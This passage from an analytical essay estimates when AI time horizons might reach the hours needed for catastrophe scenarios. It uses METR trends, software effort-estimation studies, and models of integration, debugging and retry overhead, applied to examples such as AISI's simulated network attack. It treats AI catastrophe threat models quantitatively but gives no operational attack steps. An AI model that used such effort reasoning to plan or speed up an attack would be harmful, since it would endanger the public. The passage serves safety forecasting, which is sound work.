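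The doubling time affects the whole wait. Over ten doublings, the difference between 6 and 3.6 months comes to two years, which is more than a tenfold error in the hours would add. The pace may also change along the way. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance that growth speeds up, which they modelled by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings then take 39 months instead of 60. After 60 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, so a threshold of any size would have been reached.

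Their forecast also shows how far informed people can disagree about R. They estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and cheaper. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, a factor of 80. At their median doubling time of 4.5 months, that difference alone separates the dates by 28 months. Lifland's figure was so large partly because of the choice of scale. The reasoning given for it puts the requirement at six months on real work but ten years on METR's kind of test, because tidy test problems are easier. A catastrophe is much less clearly defined than a coding job, so estimates of R for it could easily differ more.

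It is unclear what a one-year horizon would mean. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. A system with a three-year horizon might match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

### The forecast and later measurements

The six-month forecast was right. In February 2026 the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, far below 2,000. But it was above 40 hours, so the measurement could not rule out the one-week threshold that Thomas had called unlikely but possible. Soon afterwards the best systems passed 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considered its tests reliable.

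The five-year forecast now looks too slow. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every six months from there would have given about 13 hours by November 2026, but in its update that month METR estimated about a working week, or 40 hours, for the best systems. That is 4.1 doublings in 15 months, or one every 3.6 months, which matches the pace in the update. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so they are not strictly comparable.

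Other forecasters also had to revise their figures. In 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from a median of 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Planned Obsolescence predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the forecaster raised the prediction to over 100 hours. The November figure lies between the two predictions.

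If the recent pace continues, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028 rather than 2030. It would pass one work-month in mid-2027, whereas Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their original trend that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Thomas's condition is stricter than a 50% horizon of a month because he asked for reliability. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter than at 50%, so an 80% horizon of a month would arrive in early 2028. He was also thinking mainly of real work, where OpenAI's internal figures suggest a 50% horizon of about three hours for research assignments. Going from three hours to a month takes almost six doublings, which would take 21 months at 3.6 months each, without allowing for reliability. But nobody has shown that the horizon on real work is growing that fast.

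## Software projects: estimated hours against actual hours

Nobody has carried out one of these catastrophe scenarios and logged the hours, so there is nothing to check the totals against. Software companies, by contrast, estimate a project's hours before they start, often by adding up a list of steps. Many bill by the hour, so they have to record the time their staff spend, and within months they know how far off the estimate was. The work is also similar, since much of a typical scenario consists of writing programs, setting up servers and getting things to run together.

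Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, reviewed earlier surveys and found that 60 to 80% of software projects needed more hours than estimated, with an average overrun of 30 to 40%. Magne Jørgensen of Simula Research Laboratory puts the average overrun at about 30% in InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, and says it has hardly changed since the 1980s.

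Part of this overrun comes from how clients choose bids rather than from bad judgement by estimators. Clients who pick the cheapest bid tend to pick the one with the most optimistic estimate. Jørgensen sees no general tendency to underestimate where companies compete less on price, such as when they develop software for themselves. The average overrun therefore doesn't show whether adding up steps works better than estimating the whole project at once. Testing that requires an experiment in which people use both methods on projects whose true hours are known.

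### Seven teams and two real projects

In an experiment for *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen paid a large IT consultancy in Norway for the time of seven teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. They estimated the hours for two of the company's projects, which none of them knew. Project A took 1,340 hours and project B took 766. Both were ordinary business systems with screens, reports and links to other programs, and neither needed complex algorithms.

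Each team had about four hours to estimate both projects. Four teams made a summed estimate of project A and a whole-task estimate of project B, and the other three did the reverse. For the summed estimates, the teams used the company's standard list of nine kinds of work: administration, meetings, remaining analysis, design, programming, database work, testing, documentation, and installation with integration. For the whole-task estimates, they had to compare the project with earlier ones without breaking it into activities.

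| Team | Summed estimate | Whole-task estimate | Similar past projects recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1,920 hours (+43%) | B: 1,344 hours (+75%) | none |
| 2 | A: 1,054 hours (−21%) | B: 960 hours (+25%) | none |
| 3 | A: 1,152 hours (−14%) | B: 860 hours (+12%) | two |
| 4 | A: 1,496 hours (+12%) | B: 1,600 hours (+109%) | one, hours forgotten |
| 5 | B: 1,168 hours (+52%) | A: 2,200 hours (+64%) | none |
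| 6 | B: 760 hours (−1%) | A: 540 hours (−60%) | one, hours forgotten |
| 7 | B: 1,070 hours (+40%) | A: 1,500 hours (+12%) | three |

The summed estimates had an average absolute error of 23% on project A and 31% on project B, compared with 45% and 55% for the whole-task estimates.

These percentages make low estimates look more accurate than equally wrong high ones, because an estimate can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low. Team 6's estimate of 540 hours for project A was too low by a factor of 2.5, which counts as a 60% error, while team 4's estimate of 1,600 hours for project B was too high by a factor of only 2.1, which counts as 109%. Factors are a better measure for forecasts based on doubling times. Summed estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.26, and whole-task estimates by a factor of 1.57.

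The sample is only seven teams. Five of them did better with their summed estimate, but if the two methods were equally good, at least five would do so by chance 23% of the time. Jørgensen deliberately left out significance tests because he wanted to learn when each method works, rather than which is better overall.

Teams 3 and 7 were the only ones that remembered similar projects and how long they had taken (last column of the table), which may explain why they were also the only ones whose whole-task estimate was the better of the two. Their whole-task estimates both missed by 12%. Those of the other five teams missed by an average of 67%, even though all the teams spent much of their discussion looking for comparable projects. Jørgensen concludes that a whole-task estimate needs a very similar past project, and that experience is hard to transfer even from a project twice the size.

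Both methods overestimated the hours on average, which complicates the comparison. On project A, the sums averaged 1,406 hours and the whole-task estimates 1,413. The sums were more accurate because they were less scattered, as one would expect if errors in separate steps partly cancel. On project B, the sums averaged 999 hours and the whole-task estimates 1,191, so the sums were also closer to the actual hours because they were lower. Jørgensen points out that forgetting steps can make a total more accurate if it would otherwise have been too high. He suspects that the teams overestimated because both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones.

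The estimates for individual steps were also little more than intuition. In one discussion, a project manager suggested 40 hours for a set of screens. The developer thought each screen would take a day or two, so they multiplied 14 hours by eight screens, got 112 and settled on 100. Neither mentioned a screen they had built before, and only one of the seven teams explicitly compared parts of the project with earlier work when adding up its estimate.

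The company's original estimates, which were also sums, were 1,251 hours for A and 824 for B, both within 8% of the actual hours. The participants said they would normally spend longer on an estimate and be able to ask the customer questions. Someone estimating a catastrophe scenario from a written outline has no customer to ask, and in this respect is more like the seven teams than like the original estimators.

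### A project that everybody underestimated

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen obtained the opposite result at a Norwegian web development company. They asked 20 employees to estimate the work needed to put a technical encyclopaedia online, based on a two-page description from the customer. Each employee worked alone for about an hour. The company was just starting the project and planned 1,240 hours for it, but the project took 2,365. All 20 estimates were too low, and the lowest was 220 hours.

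The employees chose their own methods, which the researchers later worked out from notes and recorded discussions. The ten who had added up steps gave a median of 937 hours, which was too low by a factor of 2.5. The seven who had estimated the project as a whole gave a median of 1,260 hours, too low by a factor of 1.9. Several participants said they had forgotten activities, and the company's chief project manager also said this was the main reason the estimates were too optimistic.

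The difference between the methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). It is also hard to separate from the effect of the estimators' jobs. Eight of the ten technical staff (programmers and project managers) added up steps, compared with two of the ten designers and customer managers. The technical staff's estimates averaged 830 hours, against 1,345 for the others. Moløkken-Østvold suggests that programmers may give low estimates whatever their method, because colleagues judge them by their speed.

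The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the sums tended to be somewhat lower than the whole-task estimates. That made them more accurate for project B, which the teams overestimated, and less accurate for the encyclopaedia, which everybody underestimated. An estimator who doesn't know whether a task is likely to be overestimated or underestimated can't tell from these results which method to trust.

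Connolly and Dean's two experiments with programming students don't settle whether splitting a project into parts makes estimates more accurate. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), reports that it did in one experiment but not in the other. The jobs also took less than a week, and people can picture a job that small as a whole more easily than a project of a thousand hours.

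### Ranges that were too narrow

The seven teams also gave a minimum and a maximum for each project and said how likely the actual hours were to fall between them. Their average confidence was 86%, but only 6 of the 14 ranges (43%) contained the actual hours, three for each method. Knowing the technology didn't help. Four of the estimates came from teams in which somebody claimed to know very much about how to build the system. The ranges for those four estimates were less than half as wide as the others, relative to the estimate, and only one contained the actual hours.

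The students in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* also gave ranges that were much too narrow, but they did better when the researchers encouraged them to set generous limits. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, reports that the students' ranges, meant to contain 98% of outcomes, contained about 60% at first and about 70% after the students had learned to pay attention to the limits.

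It is hard to find out whether errors in the steps of a real project cancel. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects from six organisations and found only three that had both an estimated range for each activity and actual hours recorded for the same activities. The three projects took about 400, 500 and 1,800 hours, and their total estimates were off by 15%, 6% and 13%. Yet fewer than half of the activities stayed within their ranges, according to Jørgensen's review. Three projects are a small sample, but independent errors would produce this pattern of poor estimates for the activities and a good estimate for the total.

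*When 2 + 2 should be 5* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen) explains that only estimates of average outcomes can safely be added. Adding each step's 90% upper limit does not give a 90% upper limit for the whole project, because the steps are unlikely to all go badly at once. The total would be too high if the step limits were right, but the limits people give are usually too low.

### Thousands of tasks

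Larger datasets exist, but they mostly record single tasks. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) covers 10,266 tasks that 22 developers at one company estimated between 2004 and 2014. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analyses 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, in which developers estimated each task in minutes and then timed themselves with an electronic stopwatch.

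Jones and Nichols found that accuracy depended on who made the estimate, on the project and on how much people liked round numbers. The first two matter most when estimates are added up, because they cause errors that the steps share, and adding more steps cannot remove those. A project leader who collects estimates from several developers avoids part of this shared error, but errors that affect the whole project remain.

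The 61,817 tasks cannot show directly how accurate the projects' original totals were. The file contains only tasks on which somebody logged time, so it leaves out work that the teams planned but never did. It also includes a miscellaneous category for work that came up during the projects. The planned minutes in the file would therefore add up to a different total from the one the teams started with.

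Experienced teams had included some of the unused entries as placeholders for jobs such as fixing security problems or faults that other people's tests might uncover. Nichols, who led the data collection, explains that the teams had needed this work before and didn't want to forget it, even though they might not need it again. A catastrophe estimator could likewise include an entry for repairs, with hours that reflect how often repairs are necessary.

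### Work missing from the list

The consultant Capers Jones, who is not the Jones of the task data, writes in *Six Forms of Software Cost Estimation* (Jones, 2007) that the usual short list has five to eight phases, such as requirements, design, coding, testing and installation. Integration, quality assurance and technical writing can together take more than 25% of the effort, but they are usually not listed as phases, so an estimate based on such a list can easily leave them out.

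If the missing work makes up a quarter of the true total, the estimator has to add a third to the sum of the listed steps, because they cover only three quarters of the work. For the tennis club's booking site, 35 hours would become about 47. That is probably too much for such a small job, because the list already includes testing, though it omits a user guide and meetings with the club.

Jones's warning applies only to estimates summed from a list of phases. He rates a detailed breakdown, with perhaps 50 activities or 250 tasks, as by far the most accurate way to estimate by hand. He claims that only estimates this detailed can be accurate to within 10% in repeated trials, but the chapter gives no data for this. The seven Norwegian teams, who started from nine kinds of work and could divide them further, missed by much more than 10%.

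Those teams were also partly protected from the omissions Jones describes, because the company's list named testing, documentation and integration. The employees who estimated the encyclopaedia project had only the customer's description, and forgotten work was a common complaint. The difference between the two studies fits Jones's account, but the projects, companies and estimators also differed in many other ways.

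The right list of steps also changes with the size of the project. According to Jones, coding takes about 60% of the effort in a program of less than 1,000 lines, but often less than 15% in systems of more than a million. If coding a large system took 3,000 hours, someone who assumed the 60% share for small programs would estimate a total of 5,000 hours, whereas a 15% share would give 20,000.

### Checklists and a second method

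Estimators can guard against forgotten steps with a checklist of the things people usually forget. Jones recommends starting with all 25 activities on his standard list and crossing out those the project doesn't need. Jørgensen agrees that checklists help, mainly because people underrate possibilities they haven't been shown. For his review, he found no study of how different checklists affect software estimates, so he relied on research from other fields. In his later InfoQ overview, he considered the benefit well documented for checklists that companies adapt to their own work.

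After the 20 employees had individually estimated the hours for the encyclopaedia project, they formed five groups of four and agreed on new estimates. The group estimates were less optimistic than the average individual estimate and closer to the actual hours. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen think this was partly because the groups identified more of the necessary activities.

Jørgensen also advises making both a summed estimate and a whole-task estimate, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A sum can easily leave out activities and unexpected events. A whole-task estimate based on a finished project includes the hours spent on these, but the estimator may choose a poor comparison. Neither estimate should influence the other, so ideally different people make them. Before Team 5 added up the hours for project B, its gut feeling was more than 2,000 hours. Its final estimate was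 1,168 hours, which was 52% too high, but both members still thought it was too low.

Jørgensen recommends averaging the two estimates or, if they are far apart, gathering more information or asking another expert. Averaging the seven teams' estimates reduced the error on project A but not on project B. On project A, the individual estimates missed by 32% on average, but their mean was only 5% too high because some teams had guessed high and others low. On project B, the individual estimates missed by 45% on average, and their mean was also off by 45% because six of the seven teams had overestimated.

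### From software to catastrophe scenarios

If estimates for catastrophe scenarios were as accurate as the seven teams' estimates, the choice of method would hardly matter. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 1.57 shifts a forecast by a little over two months, and an error by a factor of 1.26 shifts it by just over one. Even the median sum for the encyclopaedia project, which was too low by a factor of 2.5, would shift it by less than five months. Only the worst of the 20 estimates was wrong by enough to shift it by a year.

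Scenario estimates are unlikely to be this accurate, however. An accurate whole-task estimate depends on comparison with a similar finished project. Software companies have finished thousands of business systems, but there is no completed catastrophe to compare with. The SolarWinds study did have a roughly similar case, but only the attackers know how many hours it took. Two of the Norwegian teams likewise remembered a similar project but not its hours, and their estimates were 109% too high and 60% too low.

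This supports adding up steps, but only if the estimator knows how to do them. Jørgensen thinks sums work when the estimators understand how to build the software and don't forget important activities. The seven teams knew this kind of work and had a list that most of the company's projects had used. An estimator who lists the steps of a scenario that has never happened can't check the list against earlier cases. The software evidence is most useful for the parts of a scenario that resemble ordinary software work, such as setting up a service on rented computers.

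The two projects in the experiment were also much smaller, taking 766 and 1,340 hours compared with the SolarWinds study's estimate of 64,000. Jørgensen lists very large projects among the challenges for which researchers have no good solution, because there is less experience to draw on and the work involves more people with different interests. The evidence may be more relevant to AISI's 20-hour estimate for its simulated network attack, which is closer in size to the students' tasks.

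Actual hours in software also depend partly on the estimate. At the web company, some projects finished on target because the team used leftover hours to improve the product, or because it delivered something simpler than planned. This makes software estimates look more accurate than they are. Attackers can lower their aims too, but they may then not reach the end state that makes the scenario a catastrophe.

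Software projects differ most from catastrophe scenarios in that they have no opponents. A customer may answer questions late or ask for changes, but wants the project to succeed and doesn't try to undo finished work. In the invented replication example, opposition raised the hours for a year by almost 120%, far more than the average software overrun of 30 to 40%. Adding the usual software overrun to the estimate for such a scenario would still leave out most of the work that opposition causes.

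## Why the sum leaves out integration, debugging and recovery

Software projects take on average 30 to 40% more hours than estimated, but that average doesn't separate the causes of the overrun. AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and takes an estimated 20 hours, is small enough to work through the possible causes one at a time. If the 20 hours are a sum of equal steps, each step takes 37.5 minutes. Both assumptions are only for illustration, because AISI published no hours for separate steps and its estimate may already include some of the work that a plain sum would miss.

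### Work between the steps

An estimator working through a list estimates the time for each item, but no item includes the work of making them function together. On the tennis club's website, the booking pages and the log-in might each work on their own, but a member who logs in halfway through a booking might lose it. Somebody has to notice this and change both parts, and the 16 hours for the pages and the 8 for the log-in may not include that work.

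The amount of such work depends on the number of joints, meaning pairs of parts that have to fit together. In a chain, each part connects only to the next, so n parts have n − 1 joints. If every part has to fit every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 joints, because each of the n parts fits with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. The table assumes ten minutes of work per joint. Its middle row has four fully connected groups of eight steps each, with the groups linked in a chain.

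| Structure of the 32 steps | Joints | Hours of integration | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31 | 5.2 | 25.2 |
| Four groups of eight | 115 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| Fully connected | 496 | 82.7 | 102.7 |

AISI's range is probably close to a chain, where each step depends only on the one before, because its builders arranged the weaknesses in order. Even so, an attacker may need something at step 25 that they found at step 4. Software usually has more connections between its parts than a chain does, though hardly any program has every part affecting all the others.

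Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, applied the same formula to people. He had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system during its design and had seen how much time programmers spend keeping each other informed. If workers must coordinate in pairs, three need three times as much communication as two, and four need six times as much. A hundred copies of an AI system would have 4,950 pairs. If one copy coordinated the others, they would need only 99 connections, but that copy would have to understand what all the others were doing.

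*The Mythical Man-Month* (2021), a blog post, reprints Brooks's estimate that designing, integrating and testing components as one coherent system takes three times the effort of writing them separately for private use. Turning a program into a product takes another factor of three. Brooks considered the two factors nearly independent and multiplied them to get nine. *The Tar Pit*, a set of lecture slides on Brooks's book, attributes the product factor to thorough testing and to documentation for users and maintainers. An attacker doesn't need to document the work for customers, so only the integration factor clearly applies. It would turn 20 hours into 60, whereas the full factor of nine would give 180.

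These multipliers are a manager's rule of thumb from the 1960s. Brooks writes in the preface to the book that OS/360 cost several times its estimate, so he had good reason to think integration expensive. But one very large operating system is weak evidence about a 20-hour job. If integration, quality assurance and technical writing took 25% of the total, which is Jones's figure, the job would take only about 27 hours.

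### Projects that cost more than their parts

The cost model COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, expresses a similar effect as an exponent:

effort = a × sizeᵇ

In the formula effort = a × sizeᵇ, size is the amount of code, and a and b are constants fitted to finished projects. If b is 1, a project ten times as large takes ten times the work. If b is greater than 1, the work grows faster than the size. Ten separate projects of size 10 take 10 × a × 10ᵇ, while one project of size 100 takes a × 100ᵇ. The ratio of the second to the first is 10ᵇ⁻¹. If b is 1.1, the ratio is about 1.26, so the large project takes about 26% more work than the ten small ones combined, for the same amount of code.

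For 32 equal parts the ratio is 32 raised to the power b − 1. If each of the 37.5-minute steps were a small separate project, and attack work grew with size in the same way as code, the 20 hours would become:

| Exponent b | Ratio of the whole to its parts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.19 | 23.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.41 | 28.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.66 | 113.1 |

Boehm's original model used exponents between 1.05, for small teams on familiar work, and 1.20, for systems under tight constraints. The exponent of 1.5 comes from two older studies at the System Development Corporation that Brooks cites. The exponent affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation, and nobody has fitted one to cyberattacks.

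Meetings, which an AI system working alone doesn't have, may not fully explain the exponent. Brooks mentions data on single programmers in which a program of about 3,200 words of code took 178 hours and one half that size took less than a quarter of the time. Taken literally, these figures imply an exponent above 2, but the programs weren't strictly comparable, so the exact value means little. Brooks still took the data as a sign that work can grow faster than size even when a programmer has to communicate only "with his memories". An AI system that must keep track of 32 steps could have the same difficulty.

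### Typical times and average times

Debugging differs from integration in that it often does belong to a step, so the estimator has somewhere to put it. The difficulty is that it takes almost no time on most occasions and a great deal on a few. Suppose a step takes 37.5 minutes nine times out of ten, but the tenth time something doesn't work and it takes five hours. Asked how long the step usually takes, an honest expert answers 37.5 minutes. The average is

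0.9 × 37.5 + 0.1 × 300 = 63.75 minutes

and 32 such steps take 34 hours on average. The expert gave the right answer for every step, and the sum is still 14 hours too low. The chance that none of the 32 steps hits a five-hour problem is 0.9³², or about 3%.

Real times vary more smoothly. A common assumption is that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which doubling the usual time is as likely as halving it. A step's time is then

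t = m × e^(σZ)

where m is the median (half of all attempts take longer), σ is the spread, and Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. To get the average, weight e^(σz) by the normal curve, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and add over all values of z. The exponents combine as

σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The term σ²/2 doesn't depend on z. What remains is an ordinary normal curve moved to the right by σ, and the area under it is still one. Therefore

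average time = m × e^(σ²/2)

With σ at 1, the average is 1.65 times the median, so 20 hours become 33. Expected times always add up to the expected total, whether or not the steps are independent, so this gap doesn't shrink as the list grows. Adding steps also makes a job less likely to finish within the sum of its median times. A job with one step does so on half of all attempts, but with 32 independent steps and σ at 1, the chance is only about 1%, because some steps nearly always run far past their medians.

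The gap between the estimate and the average is wider if the estimator gives the single most likely time instead of the median. The peak of a lognormal distribution with median m is at m × e^(−σ²), so the average is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value, or about 4.5 times when σ is 1. An estimate of 20 hours would then correspond to an average of about 90 hours.

A spread of 1 is higher than METR's March 2026 estimate of 0.78 for a single timed attempt, which was based on tasks that several people had completed. At 0.78, the average is 36% above the median, which turns 20 hours into 27. The estimate reflects both differences between people and luck on the same task, so one person who works through all 32 steps might vary less. But it includes only people who succeeded, and counting those who got stuck and gave up would probably have made the spread larger.

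Brooks's experience with software schedules also suggests that managers leave too little time for faults. He recommended a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. Few of the conventionally planned projects he examined had reserved half for testing, but most ended up using that much. Many were on time until the final system test. If the 20 hours included no testing, this ratio would double them to 40. Brooks was dividing up calendar time, though, and he warned against estimating only the coding and scaling it up, since any error in the coding estimate would then grow sixfold.

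### Retrying and starting over

Some steps fail outright and have to be done again. How much time this adds depends mainly on how far back the worker has to go. Assume that each attempt at a step takes *a* hours whether it succeeds or fails, that attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, and that the worker notices a failure at once.

If the worker only has to repeat the failed step, let N be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p the worker is back where they started:

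N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, so N = 1/p

If each of n steps takes a hours per attempt and succeeds with probability p, and failed steps are repeated until they succeed, the expected total is n × a / p hours. With 20 hours of steps and a 95% success rate, that is 20/0.95, or about 21 hours, so repeating failed steps adds only about an hour.

If any failure sends the worker back to the beginning, let E(k) be the expected time to get through the first k steps. To finish step k + 1, the worker first needs E(k) hours to reach it and then a hours to attempt it. With probability 1 − p, they must do all of it again:

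E(k + 1) = E(k) + a + (1 − p) × E(k + 1)

E(k + 1) = (E(k) + a) / p

Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this n times gives

E(n) = a × (1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ) = a × (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

When a is 0.625 hours, p is 0.95 and n is 32, the result is about 52 hours. The table gives the results for other success rates.

| Success rate per step | Repeat only the failed step | Return to the beginning |
|---|---|---|
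| 99% | 20.2 hours | 23.7 hours |
| 95% | 21.1 hours | 52.0 hours |
| 90% | 22.2 hours | 176 hours |
| 80% | 25.0 hours | 3,941 hours |

An estimator who never considers failure gets 20 hours in every row. That estimate can be nearly right or off by a factor of almost 200, depending on facts about the scenario that the times for individual steps don't include.

Most real work falls between the cases shown in the columns. If the worker saves their progress after every eighth step, they have to repeat at most eight steps after a failure, and the expected total at a 95% success rate per step is about 25 hours. Discovering failures late raises the total. If the worker can check the result only after all 32 steps, each pass takes the full 20 hours and succeeds with a probability of 0.95³², or 19%, so the expected total is 103 hours.

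AISI's range has no defenders, so it is more like the middle column. In a real network, an intruder who sets off an alarm might have to start again. The formulas also assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A worker who learns from the failure does better, but one whose approach is wrong can keep retrying without ever succeeding.

Recovery and debugging overlap, so applying all the corrections in turn would count some of the work twice. If the recorded time for a step runs until the step worked, it already includes any retries. An average of such times would leave out only the work of going back to earlier steps.

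AI systems produce the same gap between the length of a task and the length of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. If the agent repeated only the failed operations, a success rate of 25% per operation would produce that increase. If it restarted the task after every failure, a rate of 89% would be enough. In the paper's running example, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Retrying cannot take back a message, so part of the recovery would be work that was not on the original list of steps.

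Some theoretical models leave recovery out entirely. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes one in which a task consists of independent steps and succeeds only if every step does. A system with a 95% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing 13 or 14 steps. Halving the error rate raises this to 27, so in this model the time horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. But a system that notices its mistakes can finish a long task with a higher error rate. When Kwa and colleagues sorted the failed runs of two OpenAI models, 12 of 31 failures by the older GPT-4 came from repeating actions that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. In 16 of its 32 failures, o1 gave up too early.

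### How METR times people

METR's times also leave out some debugging, partly for good reasons, even though they come from timing people as they work. Such timing should include the debugging that people forget to estimate, because the clock runs while they look for the fault.

METR combines the times of several successful people with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. This gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does, so one hour and four hours combine to two hours instead of two and a half. For lognormal times, the geometric mean estimates the median, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the performance of AI systems better. This makes it suitable for ranking tasks by difficulty, but someone who used METR's times for the steps of a scenario would be adding medians. METR reports that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher,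 which would raise a 20-hour sum to 25 hours. Even that is probably too low, because METR has only a few timings per task and they often miss the slowest attempts that could happen.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks for AI systems, combines time estimates in the same way. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the midpoints. If one annotator answered 10 to 30 minutes and the other 2 to 5 hours, the task would count as 65 minutes long, while the ordinary average of the midpoints would be 115 minutes.

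METR's times also leave out failed attempts, which made up 38 to 49% of attempts at the longer tasks, depending on which of two totals from Kwa and colleagues one uses. If failures took as long as successes, the human work behind each success would be 1.6 to 2 times the recorded time, as in the retry formula. METR left failures out because some people lacked the expertise for a task or got bored, and the payment scheme encouraged them to guess or give up and move on to something more profitable. An AI system doesn't fail for those reasons. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter, especially the long ones, where fewer than half of the attempts often succeeded. METR's later study of time horizons in other domains corrects for human failure rates.

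*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how far a time limit can distort estimates of how long tasks take. METR mostly stopped people after eight hours. In the paper's example, one task takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours, but people who finish within eight hours average about 4.5 hours on both tasks.

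The contributor trusted METR's estimates even less than its timings. Nobody had completed the contributed task under METR's test conditions, so METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester, and both the tester and the contributor were paid more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Still, when the contributor removed the estimated tasks and repeated the analysis, the trend hardly changed. Such errors matter much more when estimating the length of one particular scenario than when estimating the growth rate across many tasks.

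METR's tasks also involve little recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues report that very few of them punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made it more expensive to time humans. A time measured on tasks where mistakes have minor consequences is almost no help in estimating the hours needed when one mistake sends the worker back to the start.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's times are too long. METR paid people by the hour, recruited them mainly through its own staff's contacts, and gave them tasks they knew little about. Witkin also points out that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. METR agrees at least in part, saying its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need because its workers have much less context than people who do such tasks in their jobs.

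Both criticisms can be right, because Witkin's best evidence concerns which people METR timed and the contributor's objection concerns which of their attempts METR counted. Using workers unfamiliar with the tasks probably raises the measured times most for short tasks, since reading the instructions takes up so much of them, while leaving out failed attempts lowers the times for long ones. Witkin's argument about pay is weaker. Hourly pay may have slowed down the people who finished, but METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. By METR's own account, the scheme led others to quit early, which would remove slow attempts from the data.

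### Cheap steps and expensive checking

When AISI tested its own research platform, it saw how unlisted work can make an estimate wrong. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of the platform. Of the three methods they tried, having a model review the source code took the least human effort to set up. Letting a model explore the running system on its own took more, and having a security researcher guide the model and approve each action took the most.

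The source code review turned out to need the most human time. It produced the largest number of alarming reports, but many described problems that were minor, impossible to exploit, deliberate, or already dealt with elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. The other two methods gave fewer and more conclusive results. The study shows that a forgotten step can change which of three plans needs the least human time, but AISI published no hours, so it doesn't show how large the reversal was. An attacker would also have to sort such reports, although one who doesn't mind being noticed could try to exploit each reported problem instead.

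Data on ordinary software show a similar gap on a much larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools together raised the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

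Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the commits include those made by autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

A rough calculation turns this into hours. Assume that developers worked as much as before, that AI made coding 2.4 times as fast and changed nothing else, and that every release needed the same work. If coding originally made up a share s of that work, the time per release falls to

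(1 − s) + s/2.4 = 1/1.3

This gives an s of about 40%, so someone who estimated 20 hours for the coding alone would have missed another 30. Lines of code rose almost elevenfold without the autonomous agents. Using that figure instead gives an s of about 25%, with 60 hours missed. But AI tools tend to write longer code for the same purpose, so lines of code probably exaggerate the speed-up.

Some of the missing time goes to work other than integration and debugging. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports the researchers' explanation that people still have to review changes and launch the product, and that developers must "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit". An attacker would also have to test, but would not need to find a market. Developers may also not have wanted to publish more often. In four app stores, the number of new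 apps rose while their total use did not, so demand may have been a limit too. The calculation suggests that coding hours can be a minority of the total, but it is a poor measure of what attackers would need.

### What experienced estimators may already include

These calculations all assume that the estimator left something out. But a developer who has built twenty booking sites may estimate 16 hours for the pages because earlier ones took that long, including the time spent fixing faults and an evening lost to a broken log-in. Adding a correction to that estimate counts this time twice. If the true average for the 32 steps is 33 hours and the estimator says 33, multiplying by 1.65 raises an accurate estimate to 54.

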